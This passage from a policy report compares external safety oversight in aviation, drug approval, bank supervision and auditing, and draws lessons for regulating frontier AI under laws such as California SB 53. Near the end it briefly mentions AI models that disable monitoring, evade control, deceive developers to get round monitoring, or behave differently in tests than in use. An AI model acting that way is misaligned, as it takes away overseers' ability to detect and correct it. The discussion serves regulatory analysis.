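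Alternating weeks was a sensible test of whether Boeing's inspectors were more lenient than the government's. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing them, and may have been stricter than they will be now. Agreement between the two groups is also little evidence that a plane is free of faults that neither can see at a final inspection, such as missing bolts behind a cabin wall. The FAA says it will keep assessing Boeing's safety culture, and it can now send more inspectors to earlier stages of production, where they have a better chance of finding such faults.

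### What kind of replacement aviation shows

Defenders of the aviation system can point out that grounding and redesign worked. Regulators stopped airlines worldwide from flying the MAX, Boeing's best-selling aircraft, and by the end of 2025 no investigator had blamed the redesigned software for another crash. They can also point out that 2018–2022 was the safest period in Barnett's figures, even though it includes both MAX disasters and serious failings at one of the world's two largest manufacturers.

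This is a good argument that outside control can limit the damage a careless company does. It doesn't show that outside control can fully replace safety culture, because the correction came after 346 people had died, 157 of them after the FAA had estimated that the unrepaired aircraft would keep crashing. The low average is also due in good part to the pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers who report mistakes and refuse to take chances, and nobody has run a safe airline system without them.

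Aviation therefore best fits the view that external oversight can partly replace safety culture. Confidential reporting has also succeeded in building that culture, while the attempt to build it at Boeing remains unproven. Comparable inspection results there are encouraging, but they cannot show whether a mechanic in Renton would now stop the production line over a missing record.

AI regulators would have much less experience to draw on than the FAA, which had decades of accident reports and could ground a fleet within hours. Even so, the FAA did not ground the 737 MAX until more than four months after the Lion Air crash.

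## Proof of safety before sale in medicines

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and that it works. The FDA can keep a medicine off the market without showing that it is dangerous, whereas the FAA needed a reason to ground the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash. Congress put the burden of proof on companies in two steps, each after a disaster.

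### How the burden moved to the maker

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

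Selling an untested medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had sold it as a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. The firm's owner said he felt no responsibility.

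The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it. But a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, and it could give an unapproved drug to doctors for experimental use.

Thalidomide exposed the second gap. Companies sold it as a sedative in Germany, Britain and many other countries, and pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence from 1960, and the drug never went on sale. But its American distributor had already supplied it to doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 people, many of whom did not know it was experimental. Some had babies with the same defects.

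In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a drug and to prove in well-controlled studies that it worked. Companies also had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people.

Thalidomide is better evidence for the second premise, that outside control made industries safe, than a long decline in accidents would be. The same drug was sold in some countries but kept off the market in the United States, which had far fewer injured children. But much depended on Kelsey, who resisted the company's pressure to approve it quickly. A less careful reviewer could have let the drug through under the same law.

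### The modern approval process

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States now goes through five stages:

1. It sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for human trials. The agency has 30 days to block the plan, and an ethics committee must also approve it.
2. It runs three phases of trials. Phase 1 usually gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 looks for benefits and side effects in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 typically involves several hundred to several thousand, and a lottery usually decides who gets the new drug and who gets a placebo or an existing treatment.
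3. It submits the results, including data on individual patients. The FDA's statisticians can rerun the analysis instead of trusting the company's summary.
4. The FDA may inspect the factory and some of the trial sites.
5. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can demand further studies, add warnings or withdraw its approval.

This process depends little on a company's motives, because even a company that cares only about money will run trials if it can't sell the drug without them. The drug also stays the same after the trials, so the results apply to the pills that later patients take. Researchers can count deaths, heart attacks and recoveries. If patients on the drug die more often than patients on the placebo, the regulator can refuse approval without knowing why they died or whether anyone at the company was worried.

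### Vioxx and harms that appear later

Trials can miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Trials can also miss an increase in an illness that many patients would have had anyway.

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Many patients were old enough that a heart attack was unsurprising, so their doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found that heart attacks were roughly four times as common on Vioxx as on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The FDA added the finding to the label in 2002, after long negotiations with the company. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, when a placebo-controlled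 trial showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

A company's motives mattered much more after approval than before it. Merck had to interpret an ambiguous result about a very profitable drug, and it could keep selling the drug as long as it favoured the reassuring explanation. Congress responded in 2007 by letting the FDA order new studies and label changes. According to Psychiatric Times, the agency can also require safeguards for a risky drug, such as enrolling patients in a central registry. These powers reduce the need for a company to act on early warnings itself, but someone still has to notice the warnings.

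### Ranbaxy and the insider

A company that cannot pass the required tests honestly may falsify them. Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker, sold generic medicines, which are copies of existing drugs. The maker of a generic mainly has to show that its copy reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original, instead of repeating all three phases. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) reports that Ranbaxy sometimes tested the brand-name drug in place of its own, so the results matched. The Justice Department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* reports that the government also found backdated tests and results for which no samples had existed.

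In 2004 Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, told a committee of the board that some of the data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries was fabricated. He wanted to withdraw the affected drugs and tell regulators. The directors did not support him, and he resigned. Dinesh Thakur, who had led the internal investigation, left the following year and wrote to the FDA.

The agency's inspectors had found no problems at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib factory in December 2004. They returned in February 2006, after Thakur had told them where to look, and found that staff routinely discarded raw data and that test chambers were full of drug samples with no records to identify them. Ranbaxy had almost three months' notice of the visit. Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generic drugs office for ten years, told Eban that the approval system "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant".

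The case gives some support to the third premise, that outside control works even where internal care is weak. Thakur says a Ranbaxy official told him that the company took its greatest liberties where regulation was weakest, though the official disputes this. Kumar's presentation fits Thakur's account. In Kenya, Vietnam and several other countries, Ranbaxy had not tested the drugs at all and had invented the data. For the United States, it more often took shortcuts, such as testing small batches and presenting them as large ones. The same managers seem to have cheated less where they were more likely to get caught. But they still cheated American regulators for years, and it took employees with a conscience to expose them.

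Rewards might persuade even an indifferent employee to come forward. Thakur received about $49 million, according to the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013). But he first wrote to the FDA in 2005 and says he did not know what a whistleblower was until 2007, so the money does not explain why he came forward.

The penalties were also slow. The FDA blocked imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008, but in 2011 it let the company become the first to sell a generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. Sales of that generic reached $600 million in six months. In 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and lying to the government, and agreed to pay $500 million. Sales are not profit, so these figures don't show whether the company made money from the fraud. In 2006 an FDA official told Thakur that the agency was under a lot of pressure to approve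 another of the company's generics. A regulator that can stop sales may hesitate to do so when the public wants the product.

### Fees, deadlines and the cost of delay

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications, and the agency has promised faster decisions in return. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The average review time had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency expected to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008, as KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports.

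Critics said the fees created a conflict of interest by making the FDA too dependent on the companies it judged (Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, 2008, describes the dispute). The conflict is milder than the one facing Gujarat's auditors, because a drug company cannot choose its reviewer and owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. But the fee programme expires every five years, and the agency negotiates the next set of deadlines with the industry. Companies therefore have more influence over how fast the FDA reviews drugs than over whether it approves a particular one.

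The speed of review may also affect safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline were later more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The link remained after they revised the published analysis. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) found it again in a follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the follow-up analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written a letter about the first study.

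Reviewers may rush to meet deadlines, or difficult drugs may take longer to review. If difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have done at least as badly, but in the first study they did better. Rushing is therefore a plausible cause, but the FDA withdraws so few drugs that a handful of cases can change the result. Vioxx was approved near a deadline, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, but a few more weeks of review would probably not have revealed a risk that took further trials to establish.

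Carpenter's team thought the FDA could review drugs just as quickly, and more safely, with more staff instead of deadlines. This matters for AI because Stein and colleagues recommend paying for AI evaluators partly through industry fees. A government could charge developers for reviews without promising them a quick decision.

Delaying a good drug also harms patients. If a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives a month, six more months of review would lead to 6,000 deaths, and the extra review would be justified only if it were expected to prevent more harm than that. The FDA approved most new drugs within a few months in the 1950s, but reviews lengthened as it added requirements after disasters such as thalidomide, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008). In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and done patients more harm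 than good. Regulators also have a reason to be too slow, because it is much easier for the public to identify people injured by a bad drug than people who died waiting for a good one.

A regulator can therefore approve medicines quickly without having been captured by the industry it oversees, and delay does not always protect the public. The same is true of AI, since holding back a useful model deprives people of its benefits.

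### How drug approval differs from AI testing

*Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to seriously consider an approval process for frontier AI, though it recommends several preparations first. Some bills in Congress would also have the government review AI models. Medicines show what such a process can achieve, but AI differs from them in when harm can occur, how often the product changes and what testers can measure.

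An unsold drug can harm few people outside its trials, but Brundage and colleagues note that an AI model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. During training or internal use, thieves could steal the model, or it could use its access to outside systems to do something its developers did not intend. A rule that covered only sales would repeat the gap in the 1938 Act. An AI law could close that gap by requiring permission before training or internal use, as drug law does for human trials. But a drug trial gives measured doses to a limited number of people, and the reach of a model connected to the internet is much harder to limit.

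Refusing permission to sell would also put less pressure on an AI developer than on a drug company. A drug company earns nothing from a drug it cannot sell, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write software and speed up its research. A developer indifferent to safety might be willing to wait for approval while it uses the model to build the next one.

The elixir disaster shows why changes to a product matter, since sulfanilamide was safe as a tablet but lethal in a new solvent. Drug regulators can demand fresh evidence when a company changes a formula because companies do so fairly rarely. AI developers often adjust their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. Reviewing every change would stop most useful updates, but a regulator that reviewed only large changes would have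 to know in advance which small ones were dangerous. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, which would help if the auditors had identified the right assumptions.

The hardest problem is deciding what a trial should measure. By May 2024 the FDA had let more than 800 medical devices that use AI onto the market, so using AI does not rule out approval before sale. If a program looks for tumours in scans, researchers can compare its answers with what doctors later find. But there is no accepted trial endpoint (the outcome that a trial measures) for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction and people cannot regain control, and researchers cannot wait for that to happen in order to measure it.

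Testers can measure warning signs instead, such as attempts to disable monitoring, but a plausible substitute measure can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. A trial that counted deaths then found that patients on two of the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients on a placebo.

Even a good warning sign would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model made no attempt to evade control in 3,000 independent test runs, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. At ten million similar tasks a day, that rate would produce 10,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Drug trials can make that assumption about a patient's heart, but it may not hold for a model.

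## Resident examiners and paid auditors in finance

Drug regulators mostly judge evidence that companies send them, but bank regulators also station examiners inside the largest banks, where they can watch risks build up. Any American company that sells shares to the public must hire a private auditor to check its accounts. People who want outsiders to oversee AI developers cite both arrangements, and Anthropic has compared METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to bank examiners.

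### The powers of a bank examiner

American bank examiners can demand a bank's records and question its staff. Lying to them is a crime, and a bank can show them a legally privileged document without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. Some supervisors from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have had offices inside major banks (CU Times, *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis*, 2014).

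Examiners give each bank a confidential rating. According to GAO, which audits the government for Congress, examiners score six areas from 1 (best) to 5 (worst): capital, the quality of loans and other assets, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can find cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market changes such as rising interest rates. They also give an overall score, and generally take harsher action as the scores worsen.

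When examiners find a problem, they usually start with a confidential demand called a "matter requiring attention", or a more urgent version. The bank proposes a plan and a timetable, and the examiners track its progress. If the bank is too slow, the regulator can issue a public order, fine it, or stop it from growing, paying dividends or buying other banks. In 2018 the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing until it fixed its governance, after staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The cap lasted more than seven years and, like the long closure of Davis-Besse, cost the company money until it changed.

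### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

Regulators spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser avoided this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2016; published in The Journal of Finance in 2020). The Fed supervises banks through twelve regional districts whose borders date from 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest banking group in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank that would be unremarkable in New York can therefore be among the most important in St Louis.

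According to examiners' time records for 2006–2014, the top banks in a district, roughly the largest five, received more than twice the examiner hours that their size, complexity and riskiness would predict. The researchers matched each top bank with two similar banks in other districts that ranked lower there, and compared their results from 1991 to 2014.

The share of loans in serious arrears was about 25% lower at the top banks, and their earnings varied about 40% less. The gaps were widest in downturns, when a bank failure does the most harm. The top banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly.

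The study leaves out the very largest banks, including those where examiners have permanent offices, because no similar bank elsewhere ranked low enough to serve as a comparison. The largest bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets. Very few banks in the sample failed, so the researchers measured risk indirectly. Being among the largest banks in a small district may also bring advantages that they couldn't measure. All three researchers worked for the New York Fed. But other research is consistent with their findings. Hirtle and colleagues cite studies suggesting that banks took more risk after a nearby supervisory office closed. Hirtle and Kovner's review of the evidence, *Bank Supervision*, concludes that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, though researchers agree less about its costs.

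This is some of the best evidence that outside control makes a large industry safer, but it doesn't show that such control works on firms that don't care about safety. The researchers suggest that examiners may strengthen a bank's risk managers against colleagues who want short-term profits, and so improve its risk culture. If so, supervision works partly by making people inside the bank care more about risk. The researchers couldn't determine whether that happened.

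### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their cash with it. Most of the deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected withdrawals of more than $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

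The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review describes a poor safety culture at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). SVB had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers changed the assumptions in their model instead of reducing the risk. They also switched to less cautious assumptions when the bank failed its own liquidity stress tests. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and was not tied to any measure of risk. The board often treated examiners' findings as a compliance exercise.

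Examiners had noticed much of this. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. But examiners rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 and first downgraded the bank in August 2022. They also took more than seven months to prepare a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action meant to make the bank fix its risk management, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Hewlett (2023), who ran the California agency that supervised SVB alongside the Fed, told the Senate that the time allowed for fixing problems was "not acceptable".

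The reason for the delay is politically disputed. The 2023 review partly blamed a shift in policy under Randal Quarles, who led the Fed's supervision until October 2021. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting. Scheduled supervision hours at SVB fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) cautioned that the reviewers had only about six weeks and had the benefit of hindsight.

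In a second review, the consulting firm Starling rejected the claim that Quarles or the looser rules of 2018 had caused the delays. Starling instead blamed unclear authority and a "culture of risk aversion" in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). The Fed announced these findings without releasing the full report. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had criticised the choice of Starling because of its connections to Quarles, said the review appeared to "rewrite history".

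According to both reviews, supervisors had the information and the legal power to act but were too slow to use them. In both accounts, the examiners' workplace discouraged them from acting on what they knew, which is a failure of safety culture inside the regulator.

They disagree about whether examiners looked at the right things. Michelle Bowman, who now leads the Fed's supervision, says SVB received 54 findings from 2019 onwards and that none addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks (The Ritz Herald, *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*). Yet the 2023 review lists six findings on liquidity management in November 2021 and one on interest-rate modelling a year later. Both may be right if examiners criticised the bank's plans and models in those findings without telling it to reduce the risks themselves. A witness before the House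 Oversight Committee (2023) complained that bank supervision had come to resemble management consulting.

The Fed has since changed its rules in response to this sort of criticism. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) tell examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. To issue a finding that a bank is unsafe, an examiner must now show a significant probability of significant harm, unless the harm has already happened. Examiners should normally rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem.

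Clearer priorities might have helped at SVB, but a higher burden of proof could cause the same kind of delay that both reviews criticised. Relying on internal auditors also makes outside control depend on how careful the bank itself is. Examiners can still check for themselves, but they must first find that the internal auditors are ineffective. The undelivered memorandum covered SVB's internal audit among other weaknesses.

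Regulators also struggle to keep enough staff. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) was the main supervisor of Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. San Jose Inside's *Fed Slams Its Own Oversight of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that 40% of the FDIC's posts for examining large institutions had been vacant or filled by temporary staff since 2020, partly because private firms paid more. Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025) reports that the Fed planned to cut its supervision division in Washington from about 500 people to 350 by the end of 2026. AI regulators would have to compete with even higher private salaries.

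### Deference inside the New York Fed

The New York Fed supervises many of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study systemic risk, as Beim (2014) told the Senate. Beim looked at why supervisors had not done more before the 2008 crisis. His report found that they deferred too much to banks and were reluctant to press them to change. Examiners inside the banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their work, and often believed a "non-confrontational style" would help, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*.

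One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that senior Fed officials asked Beim to remove the quotation and that he refused. Examiners also found it demoralising when a bank complained about them and their own managers did not back them up.

Beim relied on interviews, so his report doesn't show how often deference changed a decision. Wells Fargo is a more concrete case. A 2017 internal review by another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found that its examiners had known by early 2010 of more than 700 whistleblower complaints, many about pressure to sell. The examiners asked a senior executive about the complaints but did not investigate properly. The sales scandal became public years later.

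Evaluators who work inside an AI developer would face a similar difficulty. They would need engineers to explain strange results and show them what isn't in the documents, and they would learn less if everyone resented them. A bank examiner keeps her legal right to the records even if the bankers stop being friendly, but an evaluator whom the developer can ask to leave could lose access after a quarrel.

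### Enron and its auditor

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it controlled. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen's staff worked in Enron's headquarters, and the firm earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year.

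Carl Bass, a partner on Andersen's internal standards team, objected to some of Enron's accounting. After Enron complained, Andersen removed him from work on Enron's accounts. An audit firm can therefore employ people who care about honest accounts and still give the client what it wants. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, suggests protecting safety teams inside AI developers from this kind of pressure. Company boards would ratify appointments to these teams, chief executives could not freely remove members, and the teams' funding would not depend on the company's growth. Caputo still thinks AI developers would need outside regulation.

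Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight of AI will begin too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification.

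After Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, who had no reason to protect Andersen's past work. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the frauds that then came to light to estimate that, in normal times, only about a third of frauds at large American companies are exposed. In an earlier study of frauds exposed between 1996 and 2004, they found that, among the cases that management did not reveal itself, employees revealed 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, 7%. Most of these frauds began before Congress reformed auditing, but they show how much outside control depended on insiders who were willing to talk.

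### Inspecting the auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to certify its accounts personally. They can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify false ones. Directors independent of management must choose the auditor. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the partner in charge must change every five years. The Act also protects employees who report fraud.

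The company still pays its auditor, but the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some finished audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence. Their work is similar to that of the colleges in Gujarat that repeated auditors' pollution readings, except that the inspectors review the auditor's file instead of auditing the company again.

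In 2024 the board's inspectors found that 39% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms the rate fell from 26% to 20%. An auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be accurate, so these figures don't measure how many accounts are wrong. Inspectors also choose many audits because those audits look risky, so the rate across all audits may be lower. Still, many audits fall short more than 20 years after the reform, even though auditors know that an inspector may read their files.

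Inspections seem to improve audits. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those the board could inspect with those in countries that long refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Countries that refused inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits the evidence from Gujarat that auditors do better work when somebody may check it.

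Auditors can also try to cheat the inspectors. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained its confidential list of audits it planned to inspect. KPMG staff then went back over the files for those audits to improve the inspection results. The firm paid a $50 million fine in 2019. A developer or evaluator that knew in advance which tests an AI regulator would repeat could do something similar.

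The threat to close an audit firm has become less credible since Andersen's collapse left only four large firms. When KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors accepted $456 million and reforms instead of a trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another big auditor. A government that depended on two or three companies to test frontier models would have the same problem.

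### Credit rating agencies before 2008

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the one with the most favourable opinion. Investors wanted high ratings too, because regulations let them hold less capital against highly rated securities. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

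Bad models, as well as bad incentives, contributed to the agencies' faulty credit ratings. The agencies had little experience of a nationwide fall in house prices and underestimated how many borrowers would default together. An honest agency using the same model could have made that mistake too.

Almost no outsider checked the credit rating agencies' work. The SEC gained the power to inspect them only in 2007, and Congress barred it from regulating their methods. In court, the agencies argued that ratings were opinions, protected like newspaper editorials. Long after the losses, Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion and Moody's about $864 million to settle government claims.

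Public overseers can also face competition that rewards leniency. American banks can sometimes change their main supervisor by switching between a state and a national charter. Hirtle and colleagues cite research showing that a bank that switches typically gets a better rating from its new supervisor.

### Supervised self-regulation

Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces rules for its members, and a government agency oversees that body. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbrokers. It is a private non-profit funded mainly by fees and fines from the industry, but brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can inspect its members, fine them and expel them. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and can overturn its punishments.

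| Overseer | How it gets information | What it can do | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiner | Legal right to records and staff | Order changes, restrict growth, seek fines | Inspectors general and Congress, mostly after failures |
| Company auditor since 2002 | Contract, for an audit the law requires | Refuse to approve the accounts | PCAOB |
| Rating agency before 2007 | Whatever the issuer provides | Give a low rating | Almost nobody |
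| FINRA | Compulsory membership | Fine or expel | SEC |

Only the rating agencies lacked both a right to information and a regular inspector, and they failed very badly. The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had almost every power in the table, but their managers discouraged them from using those powers, so formal powers are evidently not enough on their own.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes a body like FINRA for AI developers. Each developer would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. The developers' researchers could help write the audit rules, and industry money would let the body pay market wages. It could require all members to have experts try to break a model's safeguards before release. Mark's main argument is that a developer that spends longer on safety loses customers and investors to its rivals, whereas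 a common rule delays everyone.

An AI version of FINRA would deal with the shortage of skilled inspectors better than a government pay scale could. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, while a frontier AI body might have fewer than ten, each with a board seat and a strong interest in weak rules. Mark accepts that capture is a real danger, but argues that AI companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public can't see. This is a fair point if the alternative is weak regulation, though a private body with official approval could also make it easier for Congress to do nothing more. FINRA's authority rests on the SEC's power over it and its members, so an AI version would need a government agency with similar powers behind it.

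### Whether finance became safe

Finance is a hazardous industry, and whether outsiders have made it safe depends on whose safety is meant. More than 1,600 American banks failed or needed government help to survive between 1980 and 1994, and about 500 more failed between 2008 and 2014. The 2008 crisis put millions of people out of work, although banks were among the most closely supervised companies in the country. The risk of a financial crisis has not fallen steadily the way airline deaths have.

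Since federal deposit insurance began in 1934, no depositor has lost insured money in a US bank failure. The insurance protects people when supervision fails, but it doesn't keep banks sound. It may even make them less careful, because insured customers have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money. In March 2023 the government also protected Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors to stop the panic from spreading.

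The first premise therefore holds for someone with a savings account but not for the financial system as a whole. The distinction matters for AI because a government can replace lost deposits within days but has no comparable way to compensate people for an engineered pandemic.

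## The rules and liabilities AI developers face

In December 2026 an American AI developer needs no licence to train a frontier model and no permission to release one, whereas a bank needs a charter before it takes deposits and a drug company needs the FDA's approval before it sells a drug. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, but these mainly make developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks and report the worst incidents. Congress has passed no comparable law. The European Union can do more, including impose large fines, but only since August.

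| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mostly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
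| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration | New office in the financial regulator, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, mostly large ones | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit | Emergency management agency, attorney general, private auditors | Civil penalties | January 2027, audits January 2028 |
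| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state recognition | Show expertise and independence | Government Operations Agency | Loss of recognition | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state AI law | Register and stay independent | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register, referral to the attorney general | January 2029 |

### California's safety frameworks

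Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 the following year. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a start-up that had raised billions but sold little would be exempt from most of them.

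A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, and protects the model from theft. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

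California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover internal use as well as release. The developer must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months. This avoids part of the gap in the 1938 drug law, which covered sales but not experimental use. But officials receive only summaries, and SB 53 gives them no power to test a model or stop a release.

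This is management-based regulation. A developer that trains past a certain warning sign breaks the law only if it had promised to stop there. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer indifferent to safety therefore has a legal reason to promise little, although customers and journalists can see how little it has promised.

The fine is also too small to matter much to such a developer. In the earlier example, a safety test cost $50 million. If skipping it counted as one violation, the developer would save at least $49 million even if the attorney general were certain to sue and win. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

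They also narrowed the incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) does not by itself count as a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or a catastrophic risk comes about in some other way. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers can therefore keep most near misses private, although the aviation industry learned much of what it knows from such events.

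The law's whistleblower protections are its most promising part for safety culture. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a serious danger. If one of them shows that a warning contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. But the new protections cover only staff with risk duties, and lawmakers removed contractors from them. An engineer who notices something odd while fixing the training code would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

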